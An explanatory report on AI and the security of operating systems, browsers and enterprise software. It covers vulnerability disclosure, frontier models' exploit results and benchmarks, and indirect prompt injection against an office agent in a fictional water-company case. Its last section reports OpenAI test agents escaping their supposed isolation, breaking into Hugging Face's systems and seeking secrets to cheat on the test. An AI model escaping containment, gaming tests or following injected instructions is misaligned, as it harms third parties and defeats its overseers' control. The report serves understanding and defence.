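# AI access to operating systems, browsers and enterprise software: national security stakes and safeguards

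## Core software, its flaws and the ways AI acts on it

Core software is the software that most other computing depends on. It includes operating systems such as Windows and Linux, web browsers, the code libraries and programming languages that developers reuse, and the enterprise software in which organisations keep their mail, accounts and files. Ministries, banks and power companies run much of the same core software as households, so a single flaw in it can concern a government. AI systems now search this software for flaws, carry out parts of attacks on it, and work inside it for users who have given them access. Telling these activities apart requires some knowledge of how the software fits together and what happens when someone finds a flaw in it.

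### What happens after a click

When an employee of a water company clicks a link in an e-mail, the browser fetches a page and runs its code, which may come from anyone. Browsers therefore confine that code to a sandbox, a restricted environment. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008), published when Google launched Chrome, explained that the sandbox should keep an attacker who has managed to run code through the browser from damaging the computer or reading its files.

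Chromium's technical guide, *Sandbox*, describes the arrangement on Windows. One process, the renderer, draws the page and runs its scripts. The designers assume it is already running malicious code, so they leave it with almost no rights of its own. When the renderer needs something from the rest of the computer, it sends a request to a second process, the broker, which checks the request against a policy fixed before the renderer started and then carries it out or refuses.

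Privilege means what a program or an account is allowed to do. Windows assigns each program one of five levels: untrusted, low, medium, high and system. The renderer runs at the lowest level, while the main browser process and most other desktop programs run at medium, which is enough to read the employee's documents and send mail in the employee's name. On Linux, the most important account is root, which may do nearly anything on the machine.

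All these limits depend on the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. The Chromium project acknowledges that a bug in Windows can let malicious code past the sandbox, and that there is no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling on Windows services. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed the browser sandbox escapes that came to light in 2025. They found that each exploited a component of the underlying operating system or hardware, and that none worked against the sandbox in general. An attacker who starts from a web page therefore usually needs to chain at least two flaws, one to run code in the renderer and another to get out of it.

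The employee's computer connects to the company's servers, where an account's privileges determine what it can do across the whole organisation. An employee can open their team's files, for example, while the file server's administrator can open everyone's. An attacker who takes over that server may not need the employee's laptop. In 2025, criminals exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package for running a company's operations, weeks before a patch existed, then wrote to executives at numerous organisations claiming to have stolen sensitive data. Attackers also often get in through firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, because most of these devices lack the monitoring software that defenders put on ordinary computers.

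Charrier and colleagues counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a patch was public. Operating systems accounted for 39, enterprise products for 43, and browsers for less than a tenth. They read the low browser figure as a sign that sandboxes and similar measures work, though they add that attackers have also become better at hiding, and a count of detected attacks cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

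### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a flaw to do something, such as take control of a machine. A flaw can exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, as happened with a Linux flaw nicknamed Copy Fail. Most of the dates below come from the security company Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026), and the last comes from SecPod's *CVE-2026-31431 The Nine-Year Kernel Bug Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026).

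| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | An optimisation in the kernel's encryption code introduces the flaw | – |
| 23 March 2026 | Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori reports it to the kernel's security team | 0 |
| 1 April 2026 | Developers add a fix to the main Linux source code | 9 |
| 22 April 2026 | The flaw receives the number CVE-2026-31431 | 30 |
| 29 April 2026 | The flaw becomes public, together with a working exploit | 37 |
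| 1 May 2026 | The US cybersecurity agency CISA lists it as exploited in real attacks | 39 |

The flaw, which Theori found partly with an AI-assisted scanning tool, lets anyone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine gain root privileges. Because an attacker needs access to the machine first, the danger is greatest where many customers share one kernel, as in cloud computing.

The number in the fourth row identifies a flaw. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) describe a voluntary international scheme that gives each publicly disclosed flaw an identifier, so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. The product's maker often assigns the number. The scheme sets no disclosure deadline, and NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the organizations that assign numbers do not help with patching. A number is also little guide to a flaw's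 urgency. The Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* reported 339,010 flaws in the US national database in March 2026 and 1,551 in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, fewer than one in two hundred. Many flaws in cloud services never get a number because the provider repairs them without the customer having to do anything, and a flaw without a number cannot enter CISA's catalogue.

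Most people get Linux through a distribution such as Ubuntu or Debian, whose makers package the kernel and send out updates. On 30 April, with the exploit already public, Tenable listed only one of six distributions, Arch, as patched. Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat were still working on it, and Debian and Amazon Linux remained vulnerable. CERT-EU's *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel (“Copy Fail”)* (2026), an advisory from the European Union's own security team, found at almost the same time that no distribution had shipped the fix. By either account, a fix that took nine days to write had reached few users four weeks later. Willis (2025), announcing a policy change at Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, calls this delay between supplier and distributor the "upstream patch gap" and points out that for users a flaw is fixed only once they have installed the update.

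Some of those users run machinery, and SecPod lists Siemens's SIMATIC S7-1500 industrial controllers among the affected products. Such controllers are operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, as distinct from office information technology (IT). Much OT serves critical infrastructure, which *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) defines as systems whose disruption would have severe consequences for national security, economic stability or public health and safety. The usual examples are power, water, banking, health care and communications.

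Until 23 March 2026 Copy Fail was a zero-day, a flaw unknown to anyone in a position to repair it. There was no patch, so anyone who had found it could have used it against any defender. Since 29 April it has been an N-day, a flaw that is public and has a patch but remains open on every machine that has not installed it. Neither term fits the five weeks in between well. From 1 April the fix was in public source code, where an attentive reader could have worked out the flaw before users had heard of it. Charrier and colleagues, however, call a flaw a zero-day only if someone exploited it maliciously before a patch was public, so their 90 cases leave out unknown flaws that nobody used or whose use nobody detected.

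### Disclosure and its deadlines

Lee's private report to the kernel team was the first step of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers about a flaw and publishes it only after a fix or a deadline. The deadline exists because neither indefinite secrecy nor immediate publication has worked. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC, a long-standing US coordination centre, argues that researchers without an orderly route to publication feel driven to go public to pressure vendors, while immediate publication would expose users for no gain. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days whether or not a patch exists.

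Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor 90 days to patch a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If the vendor meets the deadline, the technical details are published 30 days after the patch. Those 30 days run from when users can get the patch, and they had barely begun when Copy Fail became public. Even if they were counted from the fix in the main source code, they would have ended on day 39, two days after Copy Fail became public.

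Repair time depends heavily on the product. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public table last updated on 3 November 2026, lists repair times of 7 to 31 days for five Linux kernel flaws reported that year, 8 and 19 days for two Windows flaws, and 101 days for one flaw in a graphics chip's software. Six reports had passed Project Zero's deadline without a fix, five of them about Google's own Android and Pixel products. Microsoft ships its own updates, so the first user was protected from each Windows flaw on the day it was fixed. The table doesn't show when the fixes for the Linux flaws first reached a user, and that date is unknown.

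AI is shortening disclosure deadlines. The 90-day norm assumes, among other things, that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only one who has found it, and the researcher Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that this no longer holds. The AI developer Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion for the flaws its own models find. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for reports made from 1 January 2027, it will aim to share details after 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or as soon as a patch is out. Until then, the 90-day deadline applies. CERT/CC's experience is a reason for some caution, since it considers even 45 days tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter limit would help.

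### Three roles for AI

Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many of them run only on their developers' servers, so the developer can refuse a customer access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot withdraw those copies. An AI agent is a model that takes actions through tools over many steps, such as running programs or using a browser. A frontier model can also be an agent if someone connects it to such tools.

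An AI model can examine the code of core software, carry out an attack on it, or work inside it as an authorised agent. These roles differ in whether the work depends on a flaw in the software, who granted the access, and whose aim the work serves.

An examiner looks for flaws in a program and needs only a copy of it, not access to anyone else's running computer. Anthropic has used its Claude models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, to search open-source software in this way. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and, as far as the company knew, patched 629. The share patched is low partly because some reports were only days old and 3,225 had gone out without the outside check, so they may include false alarms. Still, the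 company identifies human review as the bottleneck.

An AI carrying out an attack acts on a system without the owner's permission, often by using a flaw, though a stolen password can be enough. An authorised agent needs no flaw, because a user or employer has given it an account or a logged-in browser. It can be unclear who has authorised an agent. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed managers at 27 Australian operators of critical infrastructure, and at all but one they heard that staff commonly used AI tools their organisation had not approved. They found no sign of agents among these tools, only chatbots operated by a person. If staff start using agents without approval too, they will be granting access that only their employer had the right to give.

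A hypothetical case illustrates the test. A company sells a file server called Harbour, which has a flaw that lets anyone who can connect to it open other people's files. Four parties use the same AI model.

The model acts as an examiner when the vendor gives it Harbour's source code and asks it to look for errors. It finds the flaw and drafts a patch so that the vendor can repair its own code. No customer's server is involved.

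An intelligence service buys a copy of Harbour and makes the same request. At this stage the model is again an examiner, and its work may be identical step for step, so the request may not show which kind of customer is asking. The difference is that the service tells nobody about the flaw, which stays a zero-day. When the service then has the model enter a foreign ministry's Harbour server, the model becomes the operator of an attack. This is true even if the service's own government ordered it, because only the ministry could authorize access.

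The criminal waits for the vendor to release a patch, has the model work out from it what the flaw was, and then uses the model to attack firms that have not yet updated. The flaw is now an N-day and the aim is money, but the model is again operating an attack. If the criminal had bought an employee's password instead, the model would have played the same role without needing a flaw.

The office worker, who doesn't know about the flaw, has the employer's approval to let the model use a Harbour account to collect last year's contracts. The model is therefore an authorised agent. While searching for a missing contract, it finds the flaw, which would let it open the finance director's folder. It stays within its authorisation if it stops and tells the worker. If it opens the folder to finish the task, it is using access that nobody gave it, as the criminal's model does, whatever the worker intended.

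One of the contracts might also contain hidden text instructing the model to send the files to an outside address. If the model follows that instruction, the attack is called indirect prompt injection. The model is then acting for an outsider through a legitimate account, without using Harbour's flaw. The vendor's patch keeps out both the intelligence service and the criminal wherever customers install it, but it doesn't protect this office against prompt injection.

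## How AI finds and exploits flaws in operating systems and browsers

A claim that an AI model can break into a browser may refer to finding a flaw, turning it into a working exploit, or chaining several exploits to get past successive defences. Finding a flaw means identifying an error in the code and showing that it is real, usually by making the program crash. A model can be good at finding flaws but fail almost completely at exploiting them, which is roughly how Anthropic described its Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

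On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The main evidence was *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic's own researchers explained how they had searched and what they had found. They withheld most of the details because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders could check only a small part of the claim at the time.

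### How the search works

The team puts a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. It asks the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that interprets raw data from the internet or handles logins may get a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, starting with the highest-rated files. Each copy gets a different file, which makes it less likely that hundreds of them will report the same bug.

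Each copy of the AI model receives little more than a request to find a security vulnerability in the program. It reads the code, guesses where an error might be and runs the program to test the guess. If it finds a bug, it provides an input that triggers the bug and steps to reproduce it.

For most of these bugs, a crash detector shows whether they are real. Operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++, languages in which a mistake can make a program read or write memory it should not touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when that happens. The team had earlier sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and all were real. AddressSanitizer can't catch logic errors, such as a login page that admits someone without an account, because they don't involve misusing memory. The team also found many of these errors but had no equally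 reliable way to confirm them.

Next, another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and matters, to filter out valid bugs that would affect almost nobody. Human experts then check the most severe ones before the maintainers hear of them. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 reports, and came within one level of it in 98 per cent. They mostly saw bugs that the model had rated severe, so agreement may be lower for less severe ones.

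### Two harmless errors in OpenBSD

OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, runs on many firewalls and routers. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the part of OpenBSD that tracks data sent over a network. A receiving computer tells the sender which ranges of data have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps it still has to fill.

When such a message arrived, OpenBSD checked the end of the range but not the start. That looked harmless, because starting a range too early normally has the same effect as starting it in the right place. A separate piece of code that added new gaps to the end of the list would fail if the list had just become empty. That also looked harmless, because the program could reach this point only if one number was both below a certain value and above a higher one.

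Computers store these numbers in a fixed number of digits, so they start again from zero after the largest, like the odometer in a car. OpenBSD's way of comparing them works only if they are fairly close together. Because OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, a message could contain a number so far out of place that both comparisons came out true, which should have been impossible. OpenBSD then tried to write to a list entry that no longer existed, and the whole machine crashed. An attacker could do this repeatedly over the network to keep the machine out of service, but would not gain control of it.

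Carlini and colleagues ran their search on OpenBSD a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody can tell beforehand which run will succeed. Even $20,000 is a small sum for a government or an organised criminal group.

Even Mythos Preview did not turn every flaw it found into a working exploit. In FFmpeg, a library that much of the world's video software uses, it found a 16-year-old flaw that years of automated testing had missed, but the team thinks an attacker would struggle to exploit it. The model also found a memory error in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines separate, but failed to build a working exploit for it.

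### From a crash to control

Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, the part that runs a web page's code, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each try to turn these flaws into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, and in another 29 attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on, without completing the exploit. Both models started from known flaws, so the difference cannot come from being better at finding them. Many of the 181 successful attempts may have exploited the same flaw.

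In another test, the models also had to find the flaws themselves. The test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs vast numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. The team graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, a full control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and went no higher. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a handful at levels 3 and 4, and ten full hijacks. Ten is a low yield from 7,000 entry points, but all ten programs were fully patched, so the model could not have used a published fix to find the flaws.

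The model also built exploits for known flaws. The researchers gave it 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts to gain root privileges with them succeeded. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a few cases the model referred to walkthroughs that human researchers had already published, so some of these results may owe more to memory than to reasoning, unlike its results with zero-days, which had no published walkthroughs.

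### Several defences at once

A single flaw in a modern kernel often lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as write to the kernel's memory. Linux loads its kernel at a random location in memory each time it starts, so an attacker who can write to that memory still does not know where to write. A second flaw can reveal the location. Mythos Preview combined two, three or four Linux flaws in this way to build nearly a dozen working exploits. Each exploit gave an ordinary user root access, which is full control of the system.

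The model found several Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. As of April 2026, all of the model's Linux exploits required the attacker to already have some access to the machine.

Mythos Preview also found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of FreeBSD, another operating system that many servers run, and wrote an exploit that gave someone with no account complete control of the server. This took several hours, and no human helped after the initial request. The usual defences did not cover that code, and FreeBSD does not randomise its kernel's position, so the model faced fewer obstacles than on Linux. An outside company had also exploited the flaw with Opus 4.6, but only with human guidance. The case is therefore better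 evidence that Mythos Preview can work independently than that it can defeat strong protection.

In browsers, the model found and combined flaws by itself until it could read and write memory. The researchers then worked with it to extend the attacks. One result was a web page that let an attacker write to the operating system's kernel as soon as someone visited it, which is about as far as a browser attack can go. The researchers published no details because none of the vendors had patched the flaws. They did publish digital fingerprints of the files, which don't show that the exploits work but will let the researchers prove later that they had the files in April.

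Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that put up a hard barrier. They expect defences of the first kind to lose much of their value, because a model running at large scale gets through tedious steps quickly. They count randomising the kernel's position in memory as a hard barrier, although their own Linux exploits got past it using a second flaw.

### What Mozilla and Microsoft found

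Mozilla's results are especially credible because Firefox's own maintainers assessed and fixed the bugs. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. Mozilla's engineers had not seen any kind of flaw that humans could find but the model could not. They also thought an elite human researcher could have found every flaw they had seen the model find.

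In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla's engineers credit the jump from 22 to 271 to better models and better technique together, so it does not measure the difference between the two models alone. After the first batch of reports, the engineers built their own search system, ran it on many machines at once and kept improving it.

Of the 271 flaws, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw, but the team generally bases the rating on the type of crash, without building an exploit to check. As with Chrome, one such flaw is usually not enough to compromise the browser. Some of the published examples are sandbox escapes, which an attacker can use only after exploiting another flaw.

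The logs also recorded many failed attempts by the AI to escape the sandbox by tampering with certain shared objects in the browser's privileged main process. Human researchers had escaped this way in earlier years, and Mozilla had responded by making those objects unchangeable by default. That design change stopped a whole family of attacks, including ones that nobody had yet thought of.

In May 2026 Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* reported that the company had used a system called MDASH to find 16 new flaws in the parts of Windows that handle networking and authentication. Four were critical and could let an attacker run code on the machine remotely. MDASH divides the work among more than 100 specialised agents, which run on several models. Some agents flag suspicious code, others argue for and against each finding, and others try to trigger the bug. One of the critical flaws spanned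 six source files, and the best evidence for it was another place in the same code where Windows did the same job correctly.

Microsoft also tested the system on known flaws. MDASH found all 21 bugs that engineers had planted in a private driver, with no false alarms. Microsoft had never published the driver, so the models could hardly have seen it in training. In old versions of two Windows components, MDASH found 96 per cent of 28 past flaws in one and all seven in the other. Microsoft concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. It bases this partly on a score of 88 per cent on CyberGym, a public test of reproducing 1,507 known flaws. It achieved that score, then the highest on the leaderboard, with generally available models. Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion because it was offering MDASH to customers in a private preview. Its engineers had also written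 a special add-on for the component with the 96 per cent result, which shows how much human expertise went into the system.

### Whether Mythos Preview finds more than other models

Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* challenged Anthropic's account with tests by AISLE, a competitor with its own AI system for finding flaws. Fort gave eight small or cheap models the single FreeBSD function that contained the flaw, along with notes on how the program used it. All eight found the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked out the full sequence of errors.

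After a reader objected, Fort also tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD function. Only one of the six models listed in the results recognised it as safe in all three runs, and three reported a flaw every time. Because those three reported a flaw even after it was fixed, their success on the original function is weak evidence that they can detect it. Fort acknowledges that the tests do not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

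*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the small models were told where to look and what kinds of bug to find. In a large program, choosing where to look is much of the work. AISLE responded with a scanner that goes through an entire codebase. According to AISLE's *System Over Model*, the scanner repeatedly found the same FreeBSD flaw using small models and no hand-picked code. AISLE already knew about that flaw, but the scanner also found new FreeBSD bugs, which maintainers confirmed. AISLE separately counted three FreeBSD security advisories from around April for Anthropic and three for itself.

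The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) went further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called it simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and criticised Anthropic for refusing to release details. The post offers no measurements of its own. His complaint about missing data is stronger than his claim about Mythos, because outsiders needed that data to test that claim or the opposite one.

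*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, comes closest to settling the matter. It found that the number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations rose sharply after Mythos Preview appeared, to 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to the model, and more searching would have produced more flaws even with an older model. The review also cites curl, a data-transfer library that other AI tools had already examined. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it searched better than those tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms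 and better judges which flaws matter. The evidence from AISLE and Microsoft fits that reading.

Critics also noted that few flaws had been publicly credited to Anthropic. By mid-April VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, could find only 40 CVE numbers crediting Anthropic's researchers or their partners, and only one that anyone had explicitly tied to Glasswing. Later evidence has largely resolved this objection. Many flaws were still secret because they had no patch, and CVE numbers are a poor way to count the rest. Mozilla gave just three CVE numbers to 316 bugs discovered internally in Firefox 150, including those Mythos Preview found. By November, outside firms had also confirmed the great majority of the open-source findings they reviewed.

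### Exploits against working defences

Two other criticisms concern the 181 Firefox exploits. The test environment imitated the process that displays web pages but left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. Anthropic also disclosed that almost every successful run used the same two bugs. Without them, the success rate fell from 72 per cent to under 5 per cent. The experiment therefore showed that Mythos Preview could reliably exploit two flaws that Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to exploit, but it provided little evidence about other flaws or a complete browser.

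Better tests followed in May. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) used 41 known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine of Chrome and Edge. V8's normal defences were on, including its own sandbox, which sits inside the larger one around the whole renderer process. The model received the source code and the patch, but no input that would trigger the bug. A program checked how many of 16 steps the model completed, from reaching the faulty line to running code of its choice.

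Mythos Preview completed the last step on 18 of the 41 bugs in the main test. The publicly available models could usually reach the bug and often crash the engine, but rarely got much further. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, and Lee and Brumley verified the results. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's total rose to 21 with a second version of the test, which included prompts to keep going or wrap up. In one case Mythos Preview produced a highly reliable exploit, while the known human-made ones depended partly on luck. Lee had discussed the same plan with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

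Accounts differ on how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best public model, did on this test. Lee and Brumley report that it got past V8's sandbox on one bug. Bugcrowd, the security company where Brumley also works, reports that it did so on about half of the bugs and achieved full code execution on two. In both accounts, it did much worse than Mythos Preview.

These results answer the objection about the two Firefox bugs, because Mythos Preview succeeded with many bugs of several types. They only partly answer the objection about the test environment, because V8 ran on its own in the test. In a real browser, the same success would give an attacker control of about one tab, still inside the renderer's sandbox. The main evidence for complete browser attacks is still Anthropic's account of exploits that it has not published.

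*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the other benchmark from May, is broader, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received a description and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to run code with privileges it should not have had. Standard defences were off in the main test. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws could be exploited in this way, so these totals somewhat understate the models' abilities. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 was ahead of Mythos Preview, with 22 successes to 12. When the defences were turned on, success rates fell substantially but not to zero.

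Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploits, and estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. On that trend, a typical leading model would have caught up around November 2026. Some people had concluded from earlier tests that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, but Epoch AI explains that several of those comparisons used an older internal version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models were already near the top score.

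### Results from the second half of 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and newer versions in September and November. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 is modestly better than Mythos Preview at developing exploits. Penligent, a security vendor, ranks Mythos 5 above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.6 did better on tests of command-line work and web research. Those skills also matter in security work, so which model is better depends on the task.

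In September, *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee et al., 2026) introduced KEX-bench, which tests how well models turn known kernel flaws into primitives. A primitive gives an attacker precise but partial control over the machine, such as the ability to write a chosen value to a chosen place in memory. Attackers combine several primitives to build a full exploit. The models received a description of each flaw and its patch, and in half of the tests they also received a working program that triggered the flaw.

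| Benchmark | Targets | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley | 41 bugs in V8, defences on | Running chosen code in V8 | Mythos Preview, 18 in the main test |
| ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues | 898 flaws in programs, V8 and Linux, defences off | Running code with forbidden privileges | Mythos Preview, 157 |
| KEX-bench, by Jang and colleagues | 45 tasks on Linux and Windows kernels | Gaining one specified primitive | Opus 4.6, 15 without a trigger program and 31 with one |

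The strongest model tested in KEX-bench was Opus 4.6, which is older than Mythos Preview, so the results are a lower limit on what the best models could do by September. Without a trigger program, it solved 14 of 25 Linux tasks but only one of 20 Windows tasks. With a trigger program, it solved 23 Linux tasks and eight Windows tasks. Jang and colleagues caution against reading this as proof that Windows is safer, because the tools, types of task and access to source code all differed. In most failures, the model reached the flaw or crashed the kernel but could not then gain precise control.

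Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the Linux tasks with the trigger programs supplied. It solved between eight and 13 of the 25 tasks in each run, but 21 at least once across the five runs. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the software needs only one success, so a score from a single run can understate the danger considerably.

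## AI agents with permission to act inside browsers, operating systems and business software

An AI agent in an office works through a person's logged-in accounts, reads e-mails and web pages that strangers wrote, and can send, change or delete things. An outsider can therefore cause a breach without any software flaw, by hiding instructions in what the agent reads (indirect prompt injection). Anthropic, which offers its own browser agent, points out that an attacker who influences such an agent can exploit its ability to visit web pages, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

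### A supplier's e-mail

An accounts clerk at Northmoor, a fictional water company, asks an AI agent to go through the morning's e-mail, match invoices to orders and keep the supplier records up to date. The clerk connects the agent to the mailbox and the company's purchasing system. The agent uses the clerk's own login for both.

An attacker who knows where Northmoor buys its pumps sends an e-mail in that supplier's name. The clerk would see an ordinary note about a delivery. The message also contains hidden text that claims the supplier has a new bank account and tells the agent to update the record.

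The model behind the agent receives the clerk's request and the text of the e-mail as one sequence. Labels can mark which part came from whom, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight. But this is only a learned tendency, unlike the fixed policy that Chrome's broker process applies to every request. This time the model treats the hidden text as part of the job, opens the purchasing system and replaces the account number. The purchasing system confirms that the clerk's login may edit suppliers and saves the change, so Northmoor's next payment for pumps goes to the attacker.

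The mail program and the purchasing system both did what their designers intended, so neither has a flaw to patch. Computer scientists call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program that acts for others with authority they lack, and it is confused when it uses that authority for the wrong party. In the standard example, which long predates AI agents, a compiler (a program that translates code) has permission to write to a computer's billing file. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrites the file.

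In ordinary software, the deputy can pass on whose request it is carrying out, so that the system checks the right person's permissions. This is harder for an office agent because the clerk wants it to use what suppliers write. If a supplier's e-mail gives a new delivery date, the agent should record it. A new bank account looks much the same in an e-mail, and the agent can distinguish the two only by what the sentence means and who sent it.

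### Misled, misused or out of bounds

At Northmoor, an outsider misled the agent. The clerk could also misuse it by telling it to pay a friend's fake invoice. Filtering hostile text out of the mail would not prevent this, because the agent would be following its user's instructions. The agent could also exceed its task. If the system stopped it from approving a large invoice, it might find a manager's saved password and use it without being asked.

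The October 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance is harder to classify. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers approached an employee in September with a fake recruitment process and a coding assignment that infected the employee's work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy containers (self-contained software packages) on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container that launched the theft of more than $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed North Korea, and the North Korean leader's sister rejected the accusation.

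The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company as listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. Neither account explains what the attackers had the tool do. They may have given it orders from the infected computer while posing as an authorised user, or planted text to manipulate its behaviour. Either way, the tool helped them get from one employee's computer to two others, while the fake interviews and malicious downloads were familiar methods that need no AI.

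### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well several models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and put them in an environment it believed was isolated. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's research infrastructure to reach the internet, found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials, and combined these with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the production systems that handle datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

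OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face had by then already announced an intrusion and said it suspected an AI agent. OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test.

No outsider had misled these agents, and OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, so they exceeded their task. How far they exceeded it is debatable, because their instructions called for "complex attack paths". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told NPR that this was the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in cyber operations. The agents had apparently chosen their target themselves. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot about what highly capable agents can do.

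Critics blame the people who ran the test. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that switching off safeguards is a human decision. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that basic engineering practice could have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous models lets the company avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), who read the incident the same way, conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that much of the near-term risk comes from poor containment, which any organisation can improve on its own systems without owning a frontier model.

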